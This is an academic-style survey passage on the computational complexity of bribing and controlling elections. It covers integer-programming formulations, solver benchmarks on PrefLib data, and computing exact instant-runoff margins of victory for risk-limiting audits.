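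For example, take the elements 1 to 6 and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}. The election has 7 candidates and 19 voters. Candidate p has one approval and each rival has four. Bribing the voters for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} to approve only p leaves all seven candidates with three approvals each. No other pair of bribes makes p a winner.

The hard part is choosing whom to bribe. A coalition casting false approval ballots doesn't have to make this choice, because every member approves only p. The problem is also easy if the briber pays separately for each approval added or removed. An algorithm can try every number of extra approvals for p and, for each number, find the cheapest way to remove enough approvals from each rival for p to win.

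*The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (Lin, 2010) classifies the complexity of problems under k-approval and under k-veto, in which each voter votes against k candidates. The table gives the largest k for which each problem is in P with any number of candidates. For every larger k, the problem is NP-complete.

| Attack | k-approval | k-veto |
|---|---|---|
| Bribing voters | 2 | 3 |
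| Adding voters | 3 | 2 |
| Deleting voters | 2 | 3 |

In the rows for adding and deleting, the problem becomes hard when each useful voter affects three rivals. Under 4-approval, for instance, a chair adds only voters who approve p, and each of them also approves three others. When each voter affects only two rivals, each voter corresponds to an edge of a graph, so polynomial-time methods for covering a graph's vertices with edges apply.

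### Few voters

Some elections have few voters and many candidates. A hiring committee of ten may consider hundreds of applicants, and a search engine that combines the rankings of several others treats each one as a voter. Attacks on the voters are then easy, because a chair can try every subset of voters, and ten voters have only 1,024 subsets. This method doesn't work for attacks on the candidates, because hundreds of candidates have too many subsets to try.

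*Elections with Few Voters* (Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014) compares the voting rules with the number of voters as the parameter. "Hard at 10" in the table means the problem is NP-hard even with ten voters.

| Rule | Adding candidates so that p wins | Deleting candidates so that p wins | Adding or deleting candidates to stop one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | W[1]-hard, in XP | FPT | FPT |
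| Veto | W[1]-hard, in XP | W[1]-hard, in XP | FPT |
| Maximin | hard at 10 | P | P |
| Borda | hard at 10 | hard at 10 | P |
| Copeland | hard at 20 | hard at 26 | P |

Destructive control is easy in every row. Under plurality and veto, many spoilers are interchangeable, for example because the same voters rank them above the disliked candidate, so the number of kinds of spoiler depends only on the number of voters.

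The W[1]-hardness proofs reduce from the problem of choosing one vertex of each colour in a graph so that every two chosen vertices share an edge. Vertices and edges become candidates. For each ordered pair of colours, two ballots list every vertex of the first colour next to its edges to the second colour. One ballot puts each vertex just before its edges, and the other puts it just after them. The chair's chosen vertex and edge each top one of the two ballots if the vertex is an endpoint of the edge; otherwise one of them tops both and gets one point too many for p to win. The number of ballots depends only on the number of colours.

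The proofs for ten voters encode a graph in which every vertex has exactly three edges. The edges of such a graph can always be divided into four groups so that no two edges in the same group share a vertex, so eight ballots can describe the whole graph.

Control by deleting candidates can be NP-hard even with one voter if deleting a candidate also removes others. For example, a committee that rejects an applicant for having too few publications may have to reject everyone with fewer. Suppose the single voter ranks many rivals above p, and deleting certain low-ranked candidates also removes groups of these rivals. Making p win with few deletions then means covering all the rivals with few groups, which is an NP-complete problem. Chen and colleagues found that this hardness holds for every rule that elects a candidate whom all voters rank first.

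Choosing party nominees can also be hard when there are few voters. *Navigating the Complexity Landscape of Nominee Selection in Schulze Voting* (2026) studies Schulze elections in which each party nominates one candidate. Deciding whether some choice of nominees makes a particular party win is W[1]-hard in the number of parties, even if the number of voters is fixed at eight or any larger even number. The problem is FPT with three voters.

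### Moderate weights and typical elections

For scoring rules with a fixed number of candidates, weighted bribery is hard only when the weights are very large. With 100 voters, two candidates and weights of up to 1,000, filling in a table of the cheapest way to buy each possible total weight takes about ten million steps, while trying every group of voters would take about $10^{30}$. The polynomial-time algorithm for more candidates is much slower because it tracks how much weight moves between each pair of preference orders. With three candidates and a total weight of 100, that allows up to $10^{72}$ combinations.

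Integer programs can handle large weights if there are few distinct ones, because voter types can be split by weight just as they can by price. Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed that when a coalition casts false ballots under ranked pairs, only its members' weights need to take few values, because everyone else's votes enter the program as constants.

Allowing a small error also helps. For plurality with both weights and prices, Faliszewski found an approximation scheme in 2008 that comes arbitrarily close to the minimum cost, in time polynomial in the input size and the inverse of the permitted error. Bredereck and colleagues have an FPT algorithm for covering with multiplicities that may leave a small fraction of the total requirement unmet. Such a shortfall matters more in an election, because a candidate who is a few points short still loses.

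The Partition reduction also produces unusual elections, in which every price equals the voter's weight and the briber has exactly enough money for a tie. Even then, an equal split is often easy to find. Forty voters with random weights of up to 1,000 form about $10^{12}$ groups, but the total weight of a group is at most 40,000. On average, more than 27 million groups share each total, so if the combined weight of all forty voters is even, some group almost certainly has exactly half of it.

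Faliszewski and colleagues pointed out that a theory of typical cases needs a probability distribution over elections, and that one both realistic and simple enough to analyse is hard to find. In candidate control with few voters, the hard instances also need a large pool of candidates. If a ten-member committee can bring back any of a dozen applicants, it has only 4,096 possible shortlists to check.

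## Giving every voter a variable and using a commercial solver

Type-count programs stay small only when there are few candidates. The alternative is to give every voter or every candidate its own 0-1 variable. This program grows with the election, but it can be written for any number of voters or candidates and can include weights and individual prices. Lenstra's theorem gives no useful running-time bound with so many variables, so whether the method works depends on how well commercial solvers perform.

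### One variable per voter

In range voting, each voter gives each candidate a number of points, and the candidate with the most points wins. Approval voting is the version in which every score is 0 or 1. Borda also fits, as long as the candidates stay the same. Let $s_v(c)$ be the points that voter v gives candidate c, and let $x_v$ be 1 if the voter may vote and 0 if the chair deletes them. To make p the only winner with as few deletions as possible, Polyakovskiy and colleagues maximise the number of voters who remain:

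$$\text{maximise } \sum_v x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_v \bigl(s_v(p) - s_v(r)\bigr)\,x_v \ge 1 \text{ for each rival } r, \quad x_v \in \{0, 1\}.$$

For the ten-voter Borda election, this program has ten variables instead of three. To make c the only winner, the chair can keep three bca and two cab voters, and c then beats b 7 points to 6. The program also covers Condorcet voting if the coefficient of $x_v$ is 1 when v prefers p to r and −1 otherwise. It includes weights and prices in the same way as n-fold programs.

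The LP relaxation of this program has a solution unusually close to a real plan, in which every variable is 0 or 1. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, returns a corner of the feasible region, where the number of fractional variables is at most the number of constraints, not counting the limits of 0 and 1 on each variable. With five candidates there are four constraints, so at most four voters have fractional values, even in an electorate of 300,000.

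Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Computational Social Choice*, study what happens when an attacker can delete or bribe any fraction of a voter. Under Borda, the problem of deleting voters is NP-hard when voters must be deleted whole, but takes polynomial time when fractions are allowed. Other attacks remain hard. For example, swap bribery under Borda with arbitrary swap prices is NP-hard even if only one type of voter accepts bribes, because the hard part is finding the right new ranking.

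### One variable per candidate

Gurski and Roos (2014), in *Binary linear programming solutions and non-approximability for control problems in voting systems*, did the same for candidates. They used the version of Copeland voting in which ties earn nothing, along with Llull's version. Let $x_c$ be 1 if the chair deletes candidate c, and let W(c) be the set of candidates that c beats head to head. With m candidates, their Copeland program is:

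$$\text{minimise } \sum_c x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_p = 0, \quad \sum_{d \in W(r)} (1 - x_d) - m\,x_r < \sum_{d \in W(p)} (1 - x_d) \text{ for each rival } r.$$

The sums count the remaining candidates that r and p beat. A rival r who stays must beat fewer of them than p does. If the chair deletes r, the program subtracts m, which is more wins than anyone can have, so the constraint holds automatically.

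In the ten-voter election, a and b have one win each. Deleting c takes away b's only win and makes a the sole winner. The program doesn't include the voters because it needs only the head-to-head results.

An exact method is attractive because Gurski and Roos also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem can always come within a fixed number k of the fewest deletions. The proof builds a larger election from k + 1 copies of the rivals, which multiplies the optimum by k + 1. An algorithm that was off by at most k in the larger election would be off by less than one deletion per copy, so it would solve the original problem exactly.

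They timed their programs in Matlab on random elections with up to about 1,000 candidates, using ten elections of each size. Choosing candidates to add took at most two minutes, while choosing candidates to delete sometimes took several hours. Each ballot was a random ranking, which they argued is good enough for measuring running times. That is doubtful, because a solver's speed depends on the structure of the problem, and real elections are more structured than random rankings.

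### Switching constraints on and off

The term $m\,x_r$ works like the large constant M in the programs for Dodgson's and Young's rules, which makes an inequality A ≤ B apply only when a 0/1 variable z equals 1:

$$A \le B + M(1 - z).$$

Polyakovskiy and colleagues use this "big M" for several rules that would otherwise need a loop over many programs.

Under plurality, deleting candidates changes some voters' favourites. Let $y_c$ be 1 if candidate c stays, and let $f_{v,c}$ be 1 if c is voter v's favourite among those who stay. Two constraints define the new favourite:

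$$\sum_{d \text{ above } c \text{ on } v} y_d \le m(1 - f_{v,c}), \qquad f_{v,c} \ge y_c - \sum_{d \text{ above } c \text{ on } v} y_d.$$

The left constraint allows c to be the voter's favourite only if every candidate above c on the ballot has been deleted. The right constraint requires c to be the favourite if c remains and every candidate above c has been deleted. Further constraints prevent deleted candidates from receiving votes and require p to be the favourite of more voters than each rival. With n voters, the program has m + mn variables.

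Under maximin, let s be p's score, and let N(x, y) now count only the remaining voters. The variable $z_{r,d}$ marks d as an opponent against whom r does badly:

$$N(p, d) \ge s, \qquad N(r, d) \le s - 1 + n(1 - z_{r,d}), \qquad \sum_d z_{r,d} \ge 1 \text{ for each rival } r.$$

The on/off variables remove the need to guess each rival's worst opponent, so with ten candidates, one program with 81 of these variables replaces 387 million separate programs. In the ten-voter election, the chair can make c the sole maximin winner by deleting six voters. This leaves one abc, one bca and two cab voters, which gives c a score of 2 and each rival a score of 1.

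Bucklin voting gives each candidate a score, the smallest number k such that more than half of the voters rank the candidate among their top k, and the lowest score wins. The program has an on/off variable for each candidate and each k, which is 1 if the candidate has such a majority. The program for deleting voters doesn't need these variables. Candidate p wins alone exactly when, for some k, more than half of the voters rank p among their top k and no rival has such a majority. Both conditions are linear, so the chair can solve one program for each k, using only the variables $x_v$.

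A destructive attack contains an "or", since at least one rival must match the disliked candidate p. For range voting, with S(c) as the score of c after the deletions, the constraints are:

$$S(p) - S(r) \le M(1 - y_r) \text{ for each rival } r, \qquad \sum_r y_r \ge 1, \qquad y_r \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Polyakovskiy and colleagues set M to the number of voters times the highest possible score. Here too, the earlier loop over rivals is simpler, because for each rival r the chair only has to delete voters, starting with those who favour p over r by the most points, until r catches up. The big-M method is more useful where stopping a candidate is itself hard, as in plurality with deleted candidates.

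### Branch and bound

The method of splitting and relaxing that solvers use is called *branch and bound*. For 0/1 variables it works as follows:

1. Solve the LP relaxation to get a bound.
2. If a 0/1 variable has a fractional value, make two subproblems, one with the variable fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1.
3. Repeat these steps for each subproblem. Drop a subproblem if its relaxation has no solution, or if its bound is no better than the best whole-number solution so far.
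4. Stop when no subproblems are left. The best solution found is optimal, and if there is none, the program is infeasible.

Solvers speed up the search by simplifying the program beforehand, looking for good solutions early and adding inequalities that cut off fractional solutions. The search is short when the bounds are close to the true optimum, and a large constant M loosens the bounds.

The nine-voter plurality election from the beginning, with four abc, three bca and two cba voters, shows why. The chair wants c to win alone. Deleting b is enough, because c then beats a by 5 to 4. In the relaxation, though, c can win without any deletions. On an abc ballot, two of the three candidates stand above c, so the big-M constraint limits c's share of the vote to 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 instead of 0. On a bca ballot the limit is 2/3. Candidate c can therefore collect

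$$4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + 3 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 2 = 5\tfrac{1}{3}$$

votes, against 4 for a and 3 for b. The bound is zero deletions, and the solver has to branch.

Removing b gives a solution that keeps a and c. If b stays and a is removed, no solution exists. If both stay, c still wins in the relaxation, so the solver must also branch on whether c is the favourite of a particular bca voter. Neither branch works, and the search ends after seven problems, including the original one, although only four line-ups include c.

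A better formulation replaces the big-M constraint with a separate one for each candidate d above c on the ballot:

$$f_{v,c} \le 1 - y_d.$$

The whole-number solutions are the same, but c can no longer collect part of a vote while a or b remains fully in the election. Any solution to the relaxation now deletes at least 6/11 of a candidate. Only whole candidates can be deleted, so at least one deletion is necessary, and the solver can stop as soon as it finds that deleting b works. However, the program is longer. With ten candidates and 5,000 voters, it has 225,000 constraints of this kind instead of 50,000.

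The problem gets worse as M grows. For example, if Gurski and Roos's program has 1,000 candidates and a rival beats 20 more of them than p does, the relaxation can satisfy that rival's constraint by deleting little more than 2 percent of the rival.

### The PrefLib tests

In tests published in 2016, Polyakovskiy and colleagues ran their constructive programs with CPLEX 12.6 on a desktop PC with a 2.0 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. For range voting, they used 331 PrefLib elections whose ballots may contain ties and converted each ballot into Borda-like points. For the other rules, they used 627 PrefLib elections with strict rankings. The chair always wanted the first candidate on PrefLib's list to win.

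| Rule and attack | Elections | Impossible | Longest run | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, deleting voters | 331 | 38 | 3.5 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Condorcet, deleting voters | 627 | 22 | 0.08 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Maximin, deleting voters | 627 | 22 | 28 seconds | 117 seconds |
| Bucklin, deleting voters | 627 | 22 | 93 seconds | 430 seconds |
| Plurality, deleting candidates | 627 | 0 | 325 seconds | 407 seconds |
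| Bucklin, deleting candidates | 627 | 0 | 8.5 hours | 28 hours |

The median range election took 0.016 seconds, and the largest had 299,664 voters. Control by deleting candidates is always possible because the chair can delete everyone but p.

The solver spent most of its time on a few elections. One election took four-fifths of the total time for plurality. Under Bucklin with deleted candidates, the solver finished 433 elections within a second each, but the six with at least 200 candidates took about 24 of the 28 hours. The largest of these has 242 candidates and five voters, and its program has more than 350,000 variables, most of which record whether a given voter ranks a given candidate among the top k.

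### How hard the test elections were

Many of the elections are small enough to solve without an integer program. Of the 627, 523 have at most nine candidates, so a chair who deletes candidates has at most 256 line-ups to try. Even with 14,081 voters, the most in this group, trying them all means reading about 3.6 million ballots, which takes a computer seconds at most. CPLEX needed up to 470 seconds for the Bucklin version in this group. The slowest plurality election has 10 candidates and 5,000 voters, so 512 recounts would have replaced its 325-second run.

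The elections with many candidates (100 to 199) have the opposite problem because they have only four or five voters, which leaves at most 32 sets of voters to keep. The Bucklin program for deleting voters still took up to 17.8 seconds on them. These runs show how long CPLEX takes to process a large program, but they provide little evidence about whether it can handle a difficult choice of voters.

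The solver is best tested on elections where both methods of enumeration fail. For deleting voters, these are the elections with hundreds or thousands of voters. The results there are impressive, since an election with 299,664 voters has far too many subsets to try. For deleting candidates, these are the 27 elections with at least 100 candidates. On those, the solver took at most 2.2 seconds for Plurality and between 1.5 minutes and 8.5 hours for Bucklin.

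Other choices made the tests harder than necessary. PrefLib groups voters with identical ballots, but Polyakovskiy and colleagues gave each voter a separate variable. Grouping would have left at most 6 variables for deleting voters in the election with 14,081 voters and three candidates. With five candidates and ties allowed, there are 541 possible ballots, so the largest range program could have had at most 541 variables instead of 299,664. Separate variables for identical voters also create many equivalent plans, which can slow down branch and bound unless the solver detects the equivalence.

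The choice of target could have made the tests easier or harder. The tests used one target per election, and the paper doesn't report how many targets were already winning or how many deletions the others needed. A first-listed candidate who already wins needs no attack, and getting a candidate just behind the leader elected is a different problem from doing so for one in last place. Trying every candidate as the target would have shown how much the choice mattered.

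### Tolerances, "infeasible" and timeouts

Solvers work with rounded numbers. In these tests, CPLEX accepted a value as whole if it was within 0.00001 of a whole number, which matters when M is large. In the destructive program for the range election with 299,664 voters and five candidates, the highest score is 4, so M is about 1.2 million. If $y_r$ is 0.99999, CPLEX counts it as 1, but the constraint still lets p lead r by about 12 points. The solver could therefore report a successful attack on a candidate who still wins. The constructive programs in the tests were safer because, with M = 14,081, the same error is only 0.14 of a vote.

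CPLEX also stops by default once its best solution is within 0.01 percent of its bound on the optimum. The objective counts the voters who remain, so when nearly 300,000 remain, the solver could stop with about 30 more deletions than necessary. Polyakovskiy and colleagues write that they solved some range elections only to within the tolerance. An attacker or auditor dealing with a margin of a few votes would need to tighten the tolerance.

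Recounting the election after the proposed deletions quickly shows whether they work. An answer of "infeasible" is harder to check. It means that no choice of values satisfies the constraints, and the proof is the whole search tree, in which every branch ends in a contradiction. Sometimes the proof is short. For instance, if every voter prefers the same rival to p, no deletion of voters can make p the Condorcet winner.

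Even a correct proof of infeasibility applies only to the program as written. In the Bucklin programs, the constraint that p's score must be lower than a rival's uses the number of voters, n, as its big M, although scores can be as high as the number of candidates. Suppose there are five voters and 46 candidates, and each voter ranks p tenth, below nine rivals whom no other voter ranks above p. Then p is in everyone's top ten, each rival is in only one voter's top ten, and p wins alone with a score of 10. The printed program requires a score of at most 4, so a solver would report that it is infeasible even though p has already won.

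Using m as the constant corrects this. The tests found 22 impossible elections under Bucklin, the same number as under Condorcet and maximin, so the mistake may appear only in the printed version. If the code also contained it, some of the reported plans for deleting candidates could remove more candidates than necessary.

A timeout proves much less than an infeasible program. A solver that runs out of time usually has a best plan so far and a lower bound. If the plan deletes 40 voters and the bound is 25, the minimum is between 25 and 40. If the solver has found no plan, the attack may or may not be possible. A timeout also doesn't show that the election resists control, since a different formulation might solve it in a second. The 2016 tests had no unsolved elections, but the later tests of control under Kemeny's rule had 45 timeouts and didn't determine whether the chair could succeed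 in those elections.

### Solver studies since 2016

*Elections with Few Candidates* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2015) reports a small test of convex-cost programs that also used real-world data, but only with few candidates. The test supports using type-count programs when they have few variables, but it provides no evidence about elections with hundreds of candidates.

*The Sensitivity of the U.S. Presidential Election to Coordinated Voter Relocation* (Cardonha, Bergman and colleagues, 2025) also uses the big-M method. It studies where a limited number of committed voters should move to give their party the best chance of winning the presidency. Moving a voter deletes them from one state's election and adds them to another's. The program contains many simulated elections, with a 0/1 variable for each state in each simulation. If the variable is 1, the party must receive more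 votes than its opponent in that state. Otherwise, a large M removes this condition. Another 0/1 variable records whether the party reaches 270 electoral votes. The program allows fractional numbers of movers, which matters little when thousands of people move.

Cardonha and colleagues found that small relocations of voters could noticeably change the probability of winning. They point out that George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, so 538 additional Democratic voters from Alabama or Georgia would have changed the result.

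Other recent studies use no solver, because the problem has a faster direct algorithm. *How to Tamper with a Parliament* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2026) computes the fewest votes that must change for a party to gain a given number of seats. It uses polynomial-time algorithms, whereas Güney (2018) modelled a similar problem for Turkish elections as a mixed integer program. In tests on real election data, simple strategies for choosing which votes to change often needed 1.2 to 3 times as many votes as the optimum, and in some cases more than 6.5 times as many. Where a party was just above the electoral threshold, changing 0.25 percent of the votes could sometimes gain another party 12.5 percent of all seats.

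Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*, also avoid integer programs for the GreedyAV rule. Their algorithm goes through the projects in order of approval and records the fewest deletions that lead to each possible amount of money left. It stores one entry for each combination of project and amount, so it is fast if the budget is not too large a number. They write that earlier research on control was mostly theoretical, with only some experiments.

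Voting researchers also use the commercial solver Gurobi. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) uses it to study a question about committee elections that involves neither bribery nor control. All but one of the experiments ran on a 2021 laptop with 16 GB of memory. The exception, with eight candidates and committees of four, ran on a machine with 128 processor cores and 256 GB of memory. A modern solver can therefore still need a powerful machine for an election with few candidates if the question requires a large program.

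The 2016 programs were not rerun in any of these studies. Current solvers and computers are faster than CPLEX 12.6 on a 2.0 GHz desktop, but nobody has measured the speedup on these elections. The 8.5-hour Bucklin run could be much shorter today. Grouping identical ballots or using tighter constraints might also shorten it, even with the old solver.

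## Margins of victory in ranked-choice elections

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) eliminates last-placed candidates one by one and passes their ballots on to the remaining candidates. A ballot that ranks none of the remaining candidates is *exhausted* and stops counting. The margin of victory is the fewest ballot changes that would elect someone else, and under IRV the published count does not show it. Australia elects its lower houses of parliament by IRV, and some US cities use it to elect mayors and councils. The single transferable vote (STV) is a related rule that fills several seats at once, as in the Australian Senate.

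Blom, Teague and colleagues point out in *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2016) that computing the margin is a bribery problem in which every voter's price is 1. This destructive bribery problem is NP-hard under IRV, and solving it takes one integer program for each elimination order, instead of one for each rival as under a scoring rule.

Auditors use the margin to decide how many ballots to check, because a close election requires a larger sample than a landslide. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they compare a random sample of paper ballots with the announced result. They keep sampling until the evidence for that result is strong enough or they have found so many errors that they recount everything. If the announced winner is wrong, the audit detects this with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. Rivest, Shen and Xia (2011), in *Complexity of Computing the Margin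 of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, proposed judging voting rules partly by how hard the margin is to compute.

### When the last round misleads

The obvious estimate of the margin of victory is the *last-round margin*, which is half the difference between the final two candidates' vote totals, rounded up. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) gives an example with 136 voters in which this estimate is far too high. In it, 55 voters rank only a, 25 rank c first and a second, 41 rank b first and c second, and 15 rank only c.

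| Round | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 41 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 41 | out |

Candidate a wins by 39 votes, so the last-round margin is 20 ballots. But the true margin is one ballot, because c was eliminated by a single vote. If one voter who ranked b first and c second names only c instead, b is eliminated with 40 votes, the other 40 ballots ranking b and then c pass to c, and c beats a by 81 to 55.

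The last-round margin also overstated the true margin in a larger election, for the seat of Balmain in New South Wales in 2011. The Greens beat the Liberals by 2,477 votes in the last round, a margin of 1,239 ballots. One round earlier, they had led Labor by only 775 votes. Moving 388 ballots from the Greens to Labor would have eliminated the Greens, so the true margin was at most 388. Many jurisdictions recount automatically only when the last-round margin is small, so they can miss close elections like this one.

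### DistanceTo

Magrino, Rivest and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections*, introduced a linear program called DistanceTo. Given an order of elimination, it finds the fewest ballots that must change to produce that order. It uses the two-list description of a bribery from earlier. For each kind of ballot R, let $n_R$ be the number cast, $m_R$ the number that change from R to something else, $q_R$ the number that change into R, and $y_R$ the number in the altered election. The program is:

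$$\text{minimise } \sum_R q_R \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_R = n_R + q_R - m_R, \quad \sum_R q_R = \sum_R m_R, \quad 0 \le m_R \le n_R, \quad q_R, y_R \ge 0,$$

together with inequalities that force the chosen order.

Suppose b drops out first, a second, and c wins. Voters may leave candidates off their ballots, so three candidates allow 15 different ballots. Many of these behave identically under this order. A ballot that reaches c stays there, so ca, cb, cab and cba all count as c. When a drops out, b has already gone, so abc counts as ac. This leaves seven kinds of ballot: a, b, c, ba, bc, ac and bac. In the first round, b must have no more votes than either rival:

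$$y_b + y_{ba} + y_{bc} + y_{bac} \le y_a + y_{ac}, \qquad y_b + y_{ba} + y_{bc} + y_{bac} \le y_c.$$

In the second round, a must have no more votes than c:

$$y_a + y_{ac} + y_{ba} + y_{bac} \le y_c + y_{bc}.$$

For the 136 ballots above, these inequalities are 41 ≤ 55, 41 ≤ 40 and 55 ≤ 81, so only the second fails. Ties count in the attacker's favour, as Magrino and colleagues assume, so the computed margin can be slightly too low but never too high.

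Four orders elect someone other than a:

| Order of elimination | Minimum of the linear program | Ballots needed |
|---|---|---|
| b, a, then c wins | 0.5 | 1 |
| a, b, then c wins | 9⅔ | 10 |
| a, c, then b wins | 9⅔ | 10 |
| c, a, then b wins | 19.5 | 20 |

The program as printed allows fractional ballots. In the first row, it changes half a ballot from bc to c, which ties b and c at 40.5 votes. Rounding the minimum up still gives a valid lower bound. Every rounded value here is achievable, but a linear program does not guarantee this in general. When a margin is only a few ballots, the last step should require whole numbers, or at least recount the election with the proposed changes.

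Grouping equivalent ballots matters more as the number of candidates grows. For a given elimination order of ten candidates, grouping reduces 9,864,100 possible ballots to 1,023 kinds.

### Building the order from the end

An election with 18 candidates has about $6 \times 10^{15}$ possible elimination orders, too many to solve DistanceTo for each. Magrino and colleagues instead build the orders backwards. They start with a possible winner, then choose the last candidate eliminated, then the one eliminated before that, and so on back to the first round.

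A partial order such as "A drops out, then C wins" fixes only the end of the count. To find a lower bound on the number of ballots that must change to produce that ending, the algorithm removes every other candidate from the ballots and solves DistanceTo for those who remain. The bound holds because any plan that produces a full order with this ending also produces the ending in the smaller election, and it changes no more ballots there. If the bound is at least as high as the number of ballots changed by a plan already found, the algorithm can discard every order with that ending. This is a branch-and-bound search that adds candidates to a partial order instead of fixing variables. The algorithm starts with the last-round margin as the number of ballots changed by the first plan.

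This bound is weak at the start of the search. With everyone but one candidate struck off, that candidate wins automatically, so every possible winner has a bound of 0. Blom and colleagues added a bound that looks at the candidates who must already have dropped out. Suppose e has to drop out before c. At that moment, e has at least its first-preference votes, f(e). Candidate c has at most Δ(c, e) votes, the number of ballots that rank c above e or name c but not e. Each changed ballot closes the gap by at most two, so the attacker must change at least

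$$\left\lceil \frac{f(e) - \Delta(c, e)}{2} \right\rceil$$

ballots if this number is positive. The bound needs only counts of ballots, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve a linear program to get it. A tighter version also excludes ballots that must be with another surviving candidate when e drops out.

Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2015), in an earlier version of the same paper, work through an example by Magrino and colleagues. There are 40 ballots for ACBD, 21 for BCAD, 10 for CABD, 10 for CAD and 5 for DBCA. D drops out first, then C, and A beats B by 60 to 26, for a last-round margin of 17. The search runs as follows, with the winner written last:

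| End of the order | Lower bound | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | Sets it aside |
| C | 0 | Extends it first |
| D | 18 | Discards it, since 18 ≥ 17 |
| A, C | 1 | Extends it |
| B, C | 10 | Sets it aside |
| D, C | 18 | Discards it |
| B, A, C | 3 | Extends it |
| D, A, C | 8 | Sets it aside |
| D, B, A, C | 3 (complete order) | Takes 3 as the best cost so far |

For D to win, for example, A must drop out before D. A has 40 first preferences, and only 5 ballots rank D above A, which gives half of 35, rounded up to 18. (The paper prints 8 for this row, but the formula gives 18, and the rest of the search is the same.)

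The complete order requires 3 ballot changes. Three of the five DBCA voters switch to DC, so when D drops out, B and C tie on 23. The attacker breaks the tie against B, and C then beats A by 46 to 40. Every order the algorithm set aside requires at least 7 changes, so the margin is 3. The algorithm scored 9 orders and solved 5 linear programs, compared with 23 orders and 20 linear programs for the 2011 algorithm.

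### Twenty-nine American elections

Blom and colleagues ran both algorithms on 29 IRV elections held in the United States between 2007 and 2014. They used CPLEX 12.5.1 on a machine with four 2.1 GHz processors. The table shows the seven elections that took the longest or had a misleading last round.

| Election | Candidates | Ballots | Last-round margin | True margin | 2011 algorithm | 2016 algorithm |
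|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce County assessor, 2008 | 7 | 312,771 | 3,650 | 1,111 | 312 programs, 0.1 s | 19 programs, 0.01 s |
| Oakland council, District 3, 2012 | 7 | 26,761 | 684 | 386 | 351 programs, 0.1 s | 19 programs, 0.01 s |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 11 | 122,268 | 1,013 | 1,013 | 26,195 programs, 91 s | 4 programs, 0.02 s |
| Aspen council, 2009 | 11 | 2,544 | 162 | 35 | 15,109 programs, 65 s | 224 programs, 1.0 s |
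| Oakland mayor, 2014 | 17 | 101,431 | 10,201 | 10,201 | unfinished | 234 programs, 5.1 s |
| San Francisco mayor, 2007 | 18 | 149,465 | 50,837 | 50,837 | unfinished | 94 programs, 1.3 s |
| Minneapolis mayor, 2013 | 36 | 79,415 | 6,949 | 6,949 | unfinished | 2 programs, 1.2 s |

The 2011 paper's algorithm solved all of its 25 elections except the San Francisco contest, where it ran out of time after 12 hours in the 2015 tests and after 72 hours in the 2016 tests. The race was a landslide, which makes it harder for this older method. The method's bounds start at zero, and it can discard an elimination order only once that order's bound reaches the number of changed ballots in the best known plan, here 50,837. The newer bound can rule out minor candidates immediately, because very few ballots rank them above the leaders.

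In 26 of the 29 elections, the last-round margin was correct. In the other three, it was between 1.8 and 4.6 times the true margin. In the Aspen council election, the true margin was 35 ballots, while the last-round margin was 162.

The newer algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case, and it did worse on a broader test set than on the narrower one. Of 261 PrefLib datasets, it failed to finish 10 within half an hour, while the older algorithm failed to finish 30. Its lower and upper bounds on the margin were at most 9 votes apart in seven of the 10 and 22 to 789 votes apart in the other three.

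Auditors who can accept an estimate can use faster methods. *Risk-limiting Audits and the Margin of Victory in Nonplurality Elections* (Sarwate, Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) gives upper and lower bounds on the margin that can be computed in polynomial time. Blom and colleagues report that the lower bound was exact in 18 of 31 elections and too low in the others, by 0.6 to 19 percent of all votes cast. An audit can safely use a lower bound, but one that is much too low makes auditors check far more ballots than necessary.

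### Lost ballots and double votes

Officials sometimes know that ballots are missing or that some people voted twice, and want to know whether this could have changed the result. This is the problem of control by adding or deleting voters. To allow only additions, Blom and colleagues set every $m_R$ to zero and drop the equation that keeps the total fixed. To allow only deletions, they set every $q_R$ to zero and minimise the sum of the $m_R$. They also stop dividing by two in the bounds, because adding or deleting a ballot closes a gap by only one vote.

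Changing the result by only adding or only deleting ballots usually takes about twice as many ballots as altering existing ones. In Aspen, adding 70 ballots could change the result, compared with altering 35. Deletion can take fewer ballots than addition, as in the 2014 Oakland mayoral election, which needed 18,283 deletions or 20,402 additions.

If officials lose fewer ballots than the addition margin, the loss cannot have changed the winner. In 2013, officials recounting the Western Australian Senate election found that 1,375 ballots were missing. The result was thrown out, and the state voted again in 2014. The 2013 election used the single transferable vote (STV), for which nobody could compute a margin at the time.

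### A parliament of many districts

To change the government in a parliament with one IRV contest per district, an attacker needs to change the result in enough districts. Blom, Stuckey and Teague compute the margin in each district and add up the smallest ones. A coalition that has W seats and needs T for a majority loses its majority once it loses W − T + 1 seats. The sum is exact because each ballot counts in only one district. Sorting the margins is enough to find the smallest ones to add because every district is worth one seat. If districts had different numbers of seats, choosing the set with the smallest total margin would be a knapsack problem.

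In the 2015 New South Wales election, the Liberal and National parties won 54 of 93 seats, with 47 needed for a majority. The eight closest seats had margins from 189 to 2,902 ballots, which add up to 10,398. That is about 0.23 percent of the 4.56 million votes cast, although the coalition led Labor by 46 to 34 percent in first preferences. (The paper puts the share below 0.1 percent, which doesn't match its own totals.)

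The last-round margins were wrong in five of the 93 seats. The largest relative error was in Lismore, where the last-round margin was 1,173 votes and the true margin was 209. Using last-round margins would have raised the total for the eight seats to 11,362.

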